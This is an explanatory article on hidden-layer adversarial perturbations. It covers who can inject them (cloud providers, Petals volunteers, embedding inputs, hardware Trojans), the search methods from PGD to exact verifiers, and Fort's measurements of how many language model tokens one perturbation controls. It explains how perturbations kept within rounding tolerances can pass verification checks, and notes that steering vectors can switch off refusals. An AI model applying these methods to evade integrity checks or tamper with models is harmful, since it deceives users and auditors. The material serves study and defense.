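# Hidden-layer adversarial perturbations and the limits set by numerical precision

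## What is a hidden-layer perturbation, and who could make one?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it on. A hidden-layer adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker makes to one of these lists partway through, chosen so that the remaining layers produce a different output. The idea comes from work on adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people can miss the change, but enough to make a classifier name the wrong object. Researchers have since applied it to language models, tampered chips and checking whether a rented computer ran a model correctly. Hardware stores the numbers in these lists with limited precision, which restricts both what an attacker can do and what a checker can detect.

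### Layers, activations and logits

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents an image classifier as a chain of functions, F = softmax ∘ Fₙ ∘ … ∘ F₁, in which F₁ takes the pixels as input and each later function takes the output of the one before. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers that one layer passes to the next while the network processes an input are called its activations, and "activation" can refer to a single number or the whole vector.

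The last layer before the softmax produces the logits, one score for each possible output. Softmax converts them to probabilities without changing their order, so the classifier's answer is the output with the highest logit. In a language model, the possible outputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model scores its whole vocabulary, adds one token to the text, and runs again on the longer text.

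### Adding δ in the middle

A network can be split after some layer l. The layers up to l compute the activations h from the input, and the later layers, g, turn h into the output g(h). A hidden-layer perturbation is a vector δ added to h, which changes the output to g(h + δ). Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, define an attack on image classifiers as finding the smallest δ for which the top-scoring output of g(h + δ) differs from that of g(h). Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, use the same split for a network on a chip, and Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, uses it for a language model.

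In a toy example, h is the pair (3, 4), and the later layers score "cat" as twice the first number and "dog" as 1.4 times the second. The scores are 6 and 5.6, so the output is "cat". Adding δ = (−0.1, 0.2) changes the scores to 5.8 and 5.88, so the output becomes "dog". The logit margin is the score of the network's original output minus the score of the output the attacker wants. An attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero, and here it drops from 0.4 to −0.08. In a real network, g is nonlinear and h can have thousands of entries, so an attacker has to search for δ, usually by following gradients.

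An adversarial input is more constrained than a hidden-layer perturbation. The attacker can change only pixels or tokens, and the change must pass through the earlier layers to affect the later ones. Someone who adds δ at layer l skips the earlier layers and can move h in any direction, including directions that no change of input could produce. Fort compares the two by counting the bits an attacker controls. Replacing one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 16 bits. Overwriting the activations at that token's position, in a model with 512 activations of 16 bits each, gives 8,192 bits, although a trained model probably does not respond to all of them.

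Kumari and colleagues tested whether the extra freedom matters in practice, using image classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial inputs to make a model resistant to them. For each hidden layer, they measured how far adversarial inputs shifted the activations on average and set the permitted size of δ in proportion to that shift. On every dataset they tried, the later layers alone were less accurate under attack than the whole network, though robustness recovered somewhat towards the end of the network.

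A network can be insensitive to changes in its input but sensitive to changes in a hidden layer. Let L_h bound how much the earlier layers can stretch a change in their input, and let L_g do the same for the later layers. The bound for the whole network, L_f, is then at most L_g × L_h. L_f can therefore be low even if the later layers amplify changes, as long as the earlier layers damp them enough. This damping weakens an input attack but not δ, which is added after the earlier layers.

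A proof about language models supports the same conclusion. Researchers often change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations, which is called activation steering. A single such vector can be enough to switch a model's refusals on or off. Mathematically, this is the same operation as h + δ. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) examines whether a prompt could produce the same activations as steering. Prompts are finite strings from a finite vocabulary, so they reach only isolated points in the space of activations. For a model that starts from random weights and trains for finitely many steps, the probability that a steered activation lands exactly on one of those points is zero. This holds both for random vectors and for the usual steering vectors, which are the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of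 prompts. An attacker can choose a vector that forces a match at one token position, but the activations will almost surely differ at the next.

The theorem covers only exact equality between vectors of real numbers, so a prompt might still produce activations close to the steered ones, or just the same text. Mishra and colleagues searched for matching prompts in three language models and found only activations well away from the steered ones, but nobody can search all prompts. The theorem also doesn't apply exactly to real hardware, which stores numbers with finite precision. A vector of 512 16-bit numbers has at most 2⁸¹⁹² possible values, and there are more 600-token prompts than that, so some prompts must share a stored vector at a given position. Even so, a successful δ is poor evidence that a user could get the same behaviour by typing.

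### What the attacker wants, and how large δ is

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce one particular output. Targeted attacks are harder, and their difficulty depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest wrong class, the hardest one and a random one. In a language model, the target can be a whole passage. Fort counts an attack as successful only if a single perturbation, kept fixed at the same early positions, makes each token of the chosen continuation score highest in turn.

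The size of δ has several measures, and they can disagree. The table gives their values for the toy case above.

| Measure | Definition | Value for h = (3, 4), δ = (−0.1, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of entries changed | 2 |
| L∞ | largest change to any single entry | 0.2 |
| L2 | Euclidean length of δ | about 0.22 |
| Relative L2 size | length of δ divided by length of h | about 4.5% |

The gap between a perturbation's L∞ and L2 norms widens as the number of entries grows. Changing each of 4,096 activations by 0.01 gives an L∞ norm of 0.01 but an L2 norm of 0.64. If the activations are all about 1 in size, the perturbation's L2 norm is about 1% of theirs.

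For images, these measures approximate what a person would notice. Nobody looks at activations, so the choice of measure depends instead on what the attacker can physically alter or what a checker compares. Clements and Lao keep L0 small because each altered neuron may need extra circuitry. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the relative L2 size. Its checker recomputes a block of layers and rejects the provider's result if the L2 norm of the difference, divided by the L2 norm of that result, exceeds a set tolerance.

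### Who is in a position to add δ

A company that runs a model for paying customers has the most direct access to it. Jin and colleagues assume that the provider controls everything outside a small protected area of the processor. It could then serve a cheaper model, send back cached answers or rewrite the reply. As long as nobody checks, it doesn't need anything as subtle as a hidden-layer perturbation.

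When a customer can audit the computation, the provider has fewer ways to tamper with it. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the model's owner publishes cryptographic fingerprints of the weights and of the network's graph of operators, where an operator is one tensor-level step such as a matrix multiplication. Anyone who doubts a result can rerun the model and narrow the disagreement down to a single operator. The fingerprints would expose swapped weights or a rearranged graph, but the provider can still add small perturbations to the intermediate results at many operators at once, hoping that each passes for rounding error. *TAO* assumes that the provider knows the model, the input and the tolerances, so it doesn't have to guess.

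A volunteer machine controls much less. In *Petals*, Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) built a system in which people pool their graphics cards to run models too big for any one card. They estimated that BLOOM, a public model with 176 billion parameters, would need 44 servers with 8 GB of graphics memory each, or 22 with the weights compressed to 8 bits. Each server runs a few consecutive blocks of layers and returns the resulting activations. The user's own computer converts the text into vectors and computes the final next-token probabilities. A dishonest volunteer therefore cannot alter those two steps or the blocks on other people's machines, but can send on any activations they choose. They can also work out the effect in advance by downloading BLOOM and running the later layers elsewhere.

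Borzunov and colleagues acknowledge that a server might return false results in order to influence other people's outputs. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) lists the same threat, although its main subject is privacy. One defense is to have each node sign a fingerprint of the activations at the boundary of its segment, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) do in *VeriLLM*. The signature exposes anyone who alters the activations in transit, but other nodes still have to recompute them to check that the node computed them honestly.

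Fort points to retrieval and image components as other places where an attacker could reach the activations of a language model that otherwise accepts only text. In some systems, an encoder turns a document or picture into vectors, which are then inserted among the vectors of the text tokens. This is an ordinary feature of serving software. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, can insert precomputed vectors at any position in a prompt, and AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* recommends the same function when a retrieval pipeline or multimodal encoder has already produced the vectors. vLLM's developers advise enabling it only for trusted users, but the danger they mention is that vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server.

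Whoever controls such a component chooses the vectors at the component's positions. They cannot change the weights, the vectors of the surrounding text or any calculation after the entry point, so nearly the whole model counts as the later layers. Someone who only uploads a doctored picture does not control the component and can change only the pixels, which the encoder then processes as usual.

An attacker who tampers with a chip acts before anyone uses the model. Clements and Lao consider someone in the supply chain, at the factory or at a supplier of circuit designs, who adds a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit with a trigger that detects a chosen condition and a payload that then alters the activations of selected neurons. One of their examples is a diagnostic device that misdiagnoses selected patients to increase sales of a drug. The attacker can read the weights if the manufacturer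 has wired them into the chip, but has no access to the training or test data. The Trojan must leave all ordinary predictions unchanged, or routine testing would reveal it, and it must be physically tiny. Its designer must also choose the trigger and δ before the chip ships, whereas a cloud provider can compute a new δ for every request.

### Where precision comes in

Precision affects all of these attackers in two ways. First, a number format can hold only certain values, so parts of δ may be lost to rounding or be too large to represent. In Petals, the servers also compress activations again before sending them over the internet. Second, correct machines can get different results. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and *Sable* (2026) lists the low-level routine and the shape of the batch as other things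 that change a result. A checker who required identical numbers would accuse honest machines, so Wang and colleagues, Yao and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues all allow a rounding tolerance, which is a difference between two runs that the checker accepts as ordinary rounding error. An attacker whose δ stays within that tolerance will pass the check.

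## How is a perturbation found that produces a chosen output?

An attacker has to search for the δ to add to the activations rather than guess it, because networks can withstand random noise and still fail under a carefully chosen change of the same size. Researchers pose this search as an optimisation problem in two ways. Let M(δ) be the logit margin when the later layers receive h + δ.

- Smallest change: minimise ‖δ‖ subject to M(δ) ≤ 0.
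- Fixed budget: minimise M(δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

*On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) formulates both the smallest-change and fixed-budget attacks for images, and the algebra is the same for activations. A smallest-change attack seeks the smallest δ that switches the output, however large that is, so the change may be big enough to notice. A fixed-budget attack keeps δ within a permitted size but may fail to switch the output. A cloud provider facing a checker with a known tolerance has a fixed-budget problem, while a chip designer who wants to add as little circuitry as possible has a smallest-change problem.

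If there are more than two possible outputs, the target has to outscore all the others, not only the original one. The attacker can measure the margin between the target and whichever other output currently scores highest.

### Gradients from the later layers alone

Both versions require the attacker to know the gradient, which lists how sensitive the margin is to a small change in each activation. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradient by running the network forwards, storing the intermediate values and then applying the chain rule backwards from the output.

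δ is added after the earlier layers have run, so h is fixed. The gradient with respect to δ therefore equals the gradient with respect to the activations at that layer, and backpropagation only has to pass through the later layers to compute it. Li (2026), in *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning*, uses this identity to perturb activations during training, in order to make classifiers more accurate rather than to attack them.

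Balda and colleagues prove that a small change in a network's input reaches the output multiplied by D_L W_L … D_1 W_1, where W_k holds the weights of layer k and D_k the slopes of its nonlinear function. A change made after layer l is multiplied only by the factors for layers l + 1 to L. An attacker needs h and the weights of these later layers, but no training data and no access to the earlier layers. A dishonest volunteer in Petals has both, because the model is public.

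One backward pass also gives the gradient at every layer it crosses, so an attacker can perturb several layers at once with little extra computation. *Regularizing deep networks using efficient layerwise adversarial training* (2017) describes a training method that needs even less computation because it reuses each layer's gradients from the previous batch of images.

### The linear approximation

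Let m be the margin before the attack, and let w be the gradient of the target's score minus the original output's score. Each wᵢ is then the rate at which the margin falls as activation i increases. For a small δ,

M(δ) ≈ m − w·δ, where w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …

The margin reaches zero when w·δ = m. How small δ can be depends on the measure of size.

For Euclidean length, w·δ is at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So ‖δ‖₂ must be at least m/‖w‖₂, with equality when δ points in the same direction as w, which gives δ = m w/‖w‖₂².

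Now suppose that no entry may move by more than t. Then w·δ is at most t(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), or t‖w‖₁, so t must be at least m/‖w‖₁. The attacker reaches this minimum by moving every entry by m/‖w‖₁, up where wᵢ is positive and down where it is negative.

If only entry i changes, then wᵢδᵢ = m and the change has size m/|wᵢ|. This size is smallest for the entry with the largest |wᵢ|, where it equals m/max|wᵢ|.

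With four activations, m = 2 and w = (3, −1, 0.5, 2), the norms of w are ‖w‖₂ = √14.25 ≈ 3.775, ‖w‖₁ = 6.5 and max|wᵢ| = 3.

| What the attacker minimises | δ | Euclidean length | Largest change | Entries changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | (0.421, −0.140, 0.070, 0.281) | 0.530 | 0.421 | 4 |
| Largest change to an entry | (0.308, −0.308, 0.308, 0.308) | 0.615 | 0.308 | 4 |
| Number of entries | (0.667, 0, 0, 0) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1 |

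All three bring the margin exactly to zero, which is a tie, so a real attack has to go slightly further.

The gaps widen in larger layers. If 4,096 activations all have |wᵢ| = 0.1, an attacker could remove a margin of 2 by moving every activation by about 0.005, a Euclidean change of about 0.31, or by moving a single activation by 20. Many tiny changes add up when they all push the output the same way, which helps explain why large networks are easy to fool.

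A perturbation with a fixed Euclidean budget of ε can lower the margin by at most ε‖w‖₂. In the four-entry example, a budget of 0.5 leaves a margin of 0.11 and the attack fails, while 0.55 is enough. If the budget instead caps the size of each entry of δ at ε, the best choice for each δᵢ is ε times the sign of wᵢ. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a well-known one-step attack, applies this rule to the network's training loss instead of the margin.

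These formulas are exact only if the later layers are linear. A common nonlinear function, the ReLU, outputs max(u, 0) for an input u, so its slope is 1 when u is positive and 0 when u is negative. Once δ is large enough to switch some ReLUs on or off, the w computed before adding δ is no longer accurate.

One remedy is to recompute the linear approximation after each step, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do in *DeepFool* (2015). They use the Euclidean formula to move to where the approximation predicts a margin of zero, and repeat until the output changes. They then multiply the total perturbation by slightly more than 1 to push the input over the boundary. If there are several wrong outputs to choose from, the attacker can compute the distance to each and move toward the nearest, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) explains. The nearest may not be the one with the second-highest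 score, because a steep gradient can make up for a larger margin.

The result isn't always the smallest possible change. According to *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023), a minimal perturbation must end on the boundary, so that scaling it down would leave the answer unchanged, and must be perpendicular to the boundary, which means parallel to the gradient there. The cat-and-dog perturbation from the previous section, (−0.1, 0.2), meets neither condition. About 84% of it would be enough to change the answer, and it is 28° away from the direction of the gradient, (−2, 1.4). The shortest δ for that example is about (−0.134, 0.094), with a length of 0.16 instead of 0.22.

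### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual method when the budget is fixed. Kumari and colleagues credit it to Madry and colleagues and describe it as repeated FGSM steps with a projection after each. Applied to a hidden layer, it works as follows:

1. Start with δ = 0 or at a random point in the permitted set.
2. Run the later layers on h + δ and compute the margin. Stop if it is below zero.
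3. Backpropagate to the perturbed layer to get the gradient at the current δ.
4. Move δ a short way in a direction that lowers the margin.
5. Project δ, which means replacing it with the nearest point in the permitted set, and go back to step 2.

For a Euclidean budget, projection shrinks δ to length ε if δ is longer than that. For a cap on each entry, it clips the entries that exceed the cap. Suppose the cap in the four-entry example is 0.35 and each step equals the Euclidean solution above. The first step takes the first entry past the cap, so clipping gives (0.35, −0.140, 0.070, 0.281) and a margin of 0.21. The second step increases the other entries in magnitude. After clipping, δ is (0.35, −0.281, 0.140, 0.35) and the margin is −0.10, so the attack succeeds.

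The step in line 4 can follow the gradient itself or only its signs. Yao and colleagues use Adam, an update rule common in training. Adam keeps running averages of each entry's gradient and of its square, then divides the first by the square root of the second. An entry with a small but steady gradient therefore moves about as far as one with a large gradient. This helps because Yao and colleagues perturb many operators at once, and the permitted changes differ greatly in size between operators. They set each operator's step to a quarter of its median error bound and project onto rounding tolerances instead of a simple ball.

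If the step size is too large, the perturbation δ can jump back and forth across the permitted set. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that PGD with a fixed step can get caught in a cycle. The basic update depends only on the current δ, so if δ returns to an earlier value, it will repeat the same path forever, and the attacker can stop there without changing the result. This doesn't directly apply to Adam, because its running averages may differ when δ returns to that value.

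According to the same paper, successful attacks often need fewer than 10 steps, but the standard PGD code in three popular libraries doesn't check for success along the way, so it wastes steps after an attack has succeeded. Yao and colleagues stop an attack when, over the last 10 updates, the margin has changed by less than 0.1% of its starting value at each update and has stayed within that same distance of zero. An attack that stalls far from success therefore keeps running.

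Implementation details also affect how small a perturbation an attack finds. *AttackBench* (2024) compares attacks on image classifiers and scores each by how close its perturbations come to the smallest that any tested attack found. On one model, five versions of ordinary PGD all succeeded on more than 99% of images, with about 1,000 forward passes each, but scored between 76 and 87 out of 100. The best version of APGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs, scored 95.8. PGD can therefore succeed on almost every image without finding the smallest perturbation.

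### Why PGD can miss a solution

Gradient steps only go downhill from where they start. Consider a single activation with a permitted change between −1 and 1 and a margin of

M(δ) = 1 − 0.4 max(δ, 0) − 3 max(−δ − 0.5, 0).

From any positive start, PGD moves to δ = 1, where the margin is still 0.6. Between −0.5 and 0, the gradient is zero, so PGD doesn't move. Only a start below −0.5 leads to δ = −1, where the margin is −0.5 and the attack succeeds. A random start falls below −0.5 a quarter of the time, so ten independent restarts have about a 94% chance of finding the solution.

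Restarts help much less when few starting points lead to a solution. If only one in a million does, a thousand restarts have about a 0.1% chance of finding a solution.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake measured these misses in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). They used an exact solver to find which images of handwritten digits were vulnerable, then counted how many of those PGD could break. PGD did very well when a change much smaller than the budget was enough, but its success rate fell sharply as the smallest adequate change approached the budget. They pointed out that someone could exploit this by training a network to look robust under PGD while it remained vulnerable.

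*SoundnessBench* (2024) is designed to catch faulty verifiers, programs that are supposed to prove a network robust. Its networks contain planted solutions that adversarial training makes hard for PGD to find, so a verifier that declares such a network safe must have a bug. These networks are deliberately difficult cases, but they show that a failed PGD run doesn't prove that no δ exists.

### Choosing a few entries to change

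Some attackers care more about altering few activations than about keeping each change small, as in Clements and Lao's chip Trojans. Saliency methods rank activations by how much changing each one could help produce the chosen output, then change the highest-ranked first.

With w = (3, −1, 0.5, 2), m = 2 and a limit of 0.5 per entry, the method first changes the first entry by 0.5, which removes 1.5 of the margin. It then changes the fourth by 0.25 to remove the remaining 0.5, which gives δ = (0.5, 0, 0, 0.25). If entries have different limits, the method should rank them by |wᵢ| times how far each entry can move. When the later layers are linear, this greedy method always changes the fewest possible entries.

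In a real network, the gradient changes after each alteration, so the attacker has to recompute it. Greedy selection can also miss combinations of activations. If the target's score rises only when two activations increase together by enough to switch on a ReLU, the score's gradient with respect to each is zero at the start, so both rank last.

The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) applies this approach to pixels. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues compared it with FGSM and their own tool, DLV, on 500 images of handwritten digits. At settings where all three succeeded on at least 97% of images, the average Euclidean distance from the original image was 0.11 for JSMA, 0.27 for DLV and 0.32 for FGSM. JSMA needed about ten minutes per image to try all ten classes, DLV took one or two minutes, and FGSM was the fastest.

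DLV instead selects the activations in a hidden layer that are furthest from that layer's average. Huang and colleagues also tried derivatives taken across several layers, but found them less effective in their experiments.

### Exact solvers

An exact solver either returns a δ that produces the chosen output or proves that none exists in the permitted set. Some exact solvers use satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a technique for deciding whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution.

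Huang and colleagues make the search finite by dividing the permitted region of a hidden layer into steps. Each selected activation can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, and the search follows sequences of such moves until they leave the region. The calculations use the SMT solver Z3. If the search covers every sequence, it finds any change of output at the points it visits. It can rule out changes between those points only if the steps are small enough that any change within a step would also appear at a visited point.

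A coarse grid can miss a change of class. Huang and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that had two inputs and classified points as above or below a curve. Around one input, they tested a grid of nine points spaced one unit apart. The network put all nine in the same class, even though the region contained points of the other class. The tool then moved to the first hidden layer, selected two of its 20 activations and found the change of class.

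DLV searches for an altered image, so it maps a hidden-layer change back to the input and discards the change if no image could produce it. Someone who can write directly to the hidden layer doesn't need this step and could also use the discarded changes.

The main obstacle is the number of combinations. With three options for each activation, 150 activations give 3¹⁵⁰ combinations, or about 4 × 10⁷¹, even if each activation moves at most one step. Huang and colleagues split the activations into groups that they assume are independent. Searching groups of sizes d₁ to d_m separately takes time on the order of 2^d₁ + … + 2^d_m instead of 2^(d₁+…+d_m). In most of their experiments on images, they also followed only a single sequence of changes, which gives up the guarantee. This let them handle a network with 138 million parameters, where altering 6,346 of the 3.2 million activations in the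 second layer changed the classification of a street sign to "bird house".

Papusha, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Incorrect by Construction*, write each ReLU as a pair of conditions instead of using a grid. If the ReLU's input is positive, its output equals the input; otherwise, the output is zero. Every other step in their networks is linear, so the whole network becomes a set of linear conditions joined by "and" and "or". They also require the target's score to exceed every other score.

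The method changes the network's biases, the constants that each layer adds. A changed bias shifts the layer by the same amount for every input, as a fixed δ would. Changing biases also keeps the problem linear, whereas changing weights in several layers would multiply unknowns together.

Bisection finds the smallest change. The solver checks whether any solution has a largest entry below α. If one does, α goes down, and if not, it goes up. Each check halves the remaining interval, so ten checks narrow it by a factor of about 1,000.

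In their main experiment, they made a digit classifier read one particular "1" as a "7" while still classifying ten other chosen images correctly. They limited each bias change to 0.25 and did not look for the smallest change that would work. The solver Z3 took four hours to find a solution, although the network had only 43 ReLUs. Rounding the network's parameters to 10 bits reduced this to 30 minutes. The solution guaranteed the answers for all eleven images, but accuracy fell from 93.0% to 87.4% overall and from 97.6% to 73.9% on images of a "1". An attacker who added δ for only one input would avoid this loss of accuracy.

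The problem's growth helps explain the running time. Each ReLU can be on or off, so 43 of them allow up to 2⁴³ patterns, or about 9 trillion. Each guaranteed image adds another copy of the network, which brings the total to 473 ReLUs. A solver can rule out most patterns without testing them, but there is no guarantee that it always will. Attacking a late layer makes the problem smaller because the solver can leave out the earlier layers.

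### Exact search in 2025 and 2026

The leading exact method today is branch and bound, which avoids examining most activation patterns. For a set of possible perturbations, the solver calculates a lower bound on the margin by replacing each uncertain ReLU with simple linear limits. If the bound is above zero, no perturbation in the set can work, and the solver discards the set. Otherwise it splits the set, for example by whether a particular ReLU is on or off, and recalculates the bound for each part with tighter limits. Any δ that an attack such as PGD finds gives an upper bound on the minimum margin, and the search ends if that bound is below zero.

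Recent work improves both bounds. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) replaces PGD with a nonlinear program that represents each ReLU exactly. On two standard sets of small images, the program found clearly lower margins than PGD across a wide range of budgets, and the full method was much faster than mixed-integer solvers. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports a smaller gain from searching the branches in a better order, which shortened average times by 17% to 30% on five networks.

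Limiting the number of entries that can change creates a different difficulty, because there are so many possible sets of entries to check. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) rules out many sets with a single bound and splits only the groups that remain uncertain. For fully connected networks with up to five altered pixels, it proved robustness in 87.2% of candidate cases, compared with 42.5% for the best earlier tool, and took 75 seconds on average. A hidden layer with 4,096 activations has about 10¹⁶ sets of five, roughly 4,000 times as many as the image.

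Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of the annual competition for these tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. They list 13 tools, with the branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN in first place. Vibecheck, in second place, took two months to build with the coding agent Claude Code.

One of the competition's tasks is close to a hidden-layer attack. A language model converts sentences into vectors, and the verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives the same answer for every vector in a 30-dimensional box. The classifier has about 4,000 parameters, and the verifier has 20 seconds per box.

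Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The competition's two image transformers have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers simplified them to make verification feasible. The designers also removed every image for which PGD found a successful attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and every image that a basic verifier could prove safe. The largest listed network has 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks allow changes to just one pixel. Qwen3-8B, a language model that Yao and colleagues attack with PGD, has about 100,000 times as many parameters as the competition's transformers.

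Many verifiers prove results in exact real arithmetic, but the network runs in rounded arithmetic, so a solution very close to the boundary may work in one and fail in the other. The 2026 competition therefore reran every claimed solution in one fixed software environment. If a solution missed the required output by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still received full points, but the solution could not overturn another tool's proof that none existed.

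### Which method suits which purpose

| Method | What it tries to minimise | What it guarantees | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | Size of δ, by a chosen measure | The true minimum, but only if the later layers are linear | One forward and one backward pass |
| DeepFool | Euclidean length | Any δ that passes the final check works, but may be too long | A few rounds of gradients |
| PGD | Margin within a budget | Any δ that passes the final check works; failure proves nothing | Often up to 1,000 passes, multiplied by restarts |
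| Saliency selection | Number of changed entries | Any δ that passes the final check works, but may change too many entries | New gradients after each change |
| Search over discrete steps | Nothing; it looks for any change of output | Complete if it covers every sequence and the steps are fine enough | Exponential in the number of activations |
| SMT with bisection | Largest change to an entry | The minimum to a chosen precision, or proof that no solution exists | Hours for a single check with 43 ReLUs per image |
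| Branch and bound | Margin within a budget | A working δ or a proof, if it finishes | Seconds to minutes on small networks, exponential at worst |

PGD can fail to find a δ that works even when one exists. This matters little to an attacker, who needs only one and can test each candidate by running the later layers. It matters more to a defender, because for a network the size of a language model, the available evidence of safety is usually that PGD failed, and a better search might still succeed.

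## How much of a language model's output can one perturbation control?

A language model writes one token at a time, so an attacker who wants a particular passage has to control many outputs in a row. Fort measured how long that passage can be when the attacker changes the activations at one token position. The attacker could control about 24 tokens in a model with 70 million parameters and about 128 in one with 1.4 billion.

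Fort suspected that small changes fool image classifiers so easily because the input is much larger than the output. A standard input image contains 150,528 numbers, while the answer is one of 1,000 classes, which takes only 10 bits to specify. Language models offered a way to test this idea, because an experimenter can vary both the number of activations attacked and the length of the text the attack tries to force.

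### Fort's experiment

Each trial had a context, the text the model has already read, and a target, the t tokens the attacker wants next. Fort drew the tokens for both at random from the vocabulary, so the target was gibberish that the model would almost never write on its own. He added the perturbation δ to the activations right after the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. The perturbation changed the first a positions, which in most runs were the whole context.

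Fort searched for δ by using Adam to minimise the cross-entropy of the target, which is low when the model gives each target token a high probability. The search took 300 steps at a step size of 0.1. Unlike PGD, it had no projection step, so the size of δ was not limited. An attack succeeded if one fixed δ made every target token the highest-scoring token at its position. Fort tried targets of different lengths, fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rates and defined t_max as the length at which the rate fell to 50%.

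The paper's text describes this rate as the share of attacks that succeed, but its captions describe it as the share of target tokens that come out right. If the captions are correct, an attacker at t_max gets about half the tokens right, which is a much weaker result than getting the whole text right half the time.

### From bits to tokens

Fort's theory compares the bits an attacker controls with the bits needed to specify the target. Suppose each position has d activations of p bits each. The attacker can then choose among 2^(dp) settings. The model always picks the highest-scoring token, so each setting leads to one text. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^t texts of length t, and the attacker can reach all of them only if 2^(dp) ≥ V^t. Taking logarithms gives

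t ≤ dp / log₂V.

For the earlier example, with d = 512, p = 16 and V = 50,000, the limit is 8,192 / 15.6, or about 525 tokens. The number of possible settings is 2⁸¹⁹², not 2²⁰⁴⁸ as the paper states. The error probably comes from computing 16⁵¹² instead of (2¹⁶)⁵¹², and it doesn't affect the results, which use the correct 8,192 bits.

Controlling a positions multiplies the attacker's bits by a, and controlling only a fraction f of the activations at each position multiplies them by f. Fort also made a single δ work on n contexts at once, each with its own target, which multiplies the output bits by n. Real models fall short of the limit, so Fort introduced the attack resistance χ, the number of input bits needed to control one output bit:

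χ · n · t_max · log₂V = a · f · d · p.

The attack multiplier κ is the value of t_max when one δ controls all the activations at one position for one context. Setting a = f = n = 1 therefore gives χκ log₂V = dp, and dividing the general equation by this one gives

t_max = κfa/n.

On Pythia-1.4B, Fort tested 12 combinations of a, f and n, and the results lay close to this line. The fitted κ was about 119 when only a and n varied, and 128 when f varied too. Attacking only half the activations therefore reduces control about as much as using the same δ for two contexts.

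The table gives Fort's results for all eight models. The last column is κ log₂V / d, calculated from them.

| Model | Parameters | d | κ (tokens) | χ | Output bits per activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 | 0.74 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 | 0.74 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 | 1.07 |
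| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 | 0.33 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 | 0.60 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 | 0.98 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 | 0.64 |

In the abstract, Fort gives χ as roughly 16 to 25 and calls it remarkably constant. That range is about right for the five Pythia models, but across all the models χ runs from 15 to 49. The theory also predicts that κ grows in proportion to d, which holds only loosely. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same d, but κ is almost twice as high for Phi-1.5 as for Phi-1. Pythia-2.8B has more activations per position than Pythia-1.4B but a lower κ.

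### Changing tokens instead

Fort also attacked Pythia-70M by replacing tokens in a random 40-token context. Fort went through the first a positions in order, tried every token in the vocabulary at each, and kept the best one. Forcing one output token took about 12 replacements, two took 17 and four took 33, or roughly eight per output token for the longer targets.

Changing the activations at one position controls 24 tokens in the same model, about 200 times as many as replacing the token there. The bit count predicts a factor of 525. Per bit, however, replacing tokens works better, with a χ of 8.3 compared with 21.7 for activations. Fort attributes this to the model being trained on tokens and never on arbitrary vectors. The per-bit gap may be even wider, because the token search never revisited earlier choices to improve them.

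### What the bit count leaves out

χ is hard to interpret because the formula counts all 16 bits of each activation, even though Fort suspects that models don't use all of them. Storing Pythia-70M's activations in FP32 would double p. If κ stayed at 24.2, χ would also double, to 43, but the model would be no harder to attack. Output bits per activation are a better measure because they don't depend on p, and in Fort's experiments they never rise much above one.

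Pythia-70M's activations have 2⁸¹⁹² possible settings per position, but 24 tokens take only about 378 bits to specify, so most of the settings must be redundant. If every 24-token text corresponded to the same number of settings, that number would be about 2⁷⁸⁰⁰. An attacker doesn't need to set every activation to one exact value, which is encouraging for attacks on hardware that rounds values.

κ is also only as good as the search behind it, so the measured value may be too low and χ too high.

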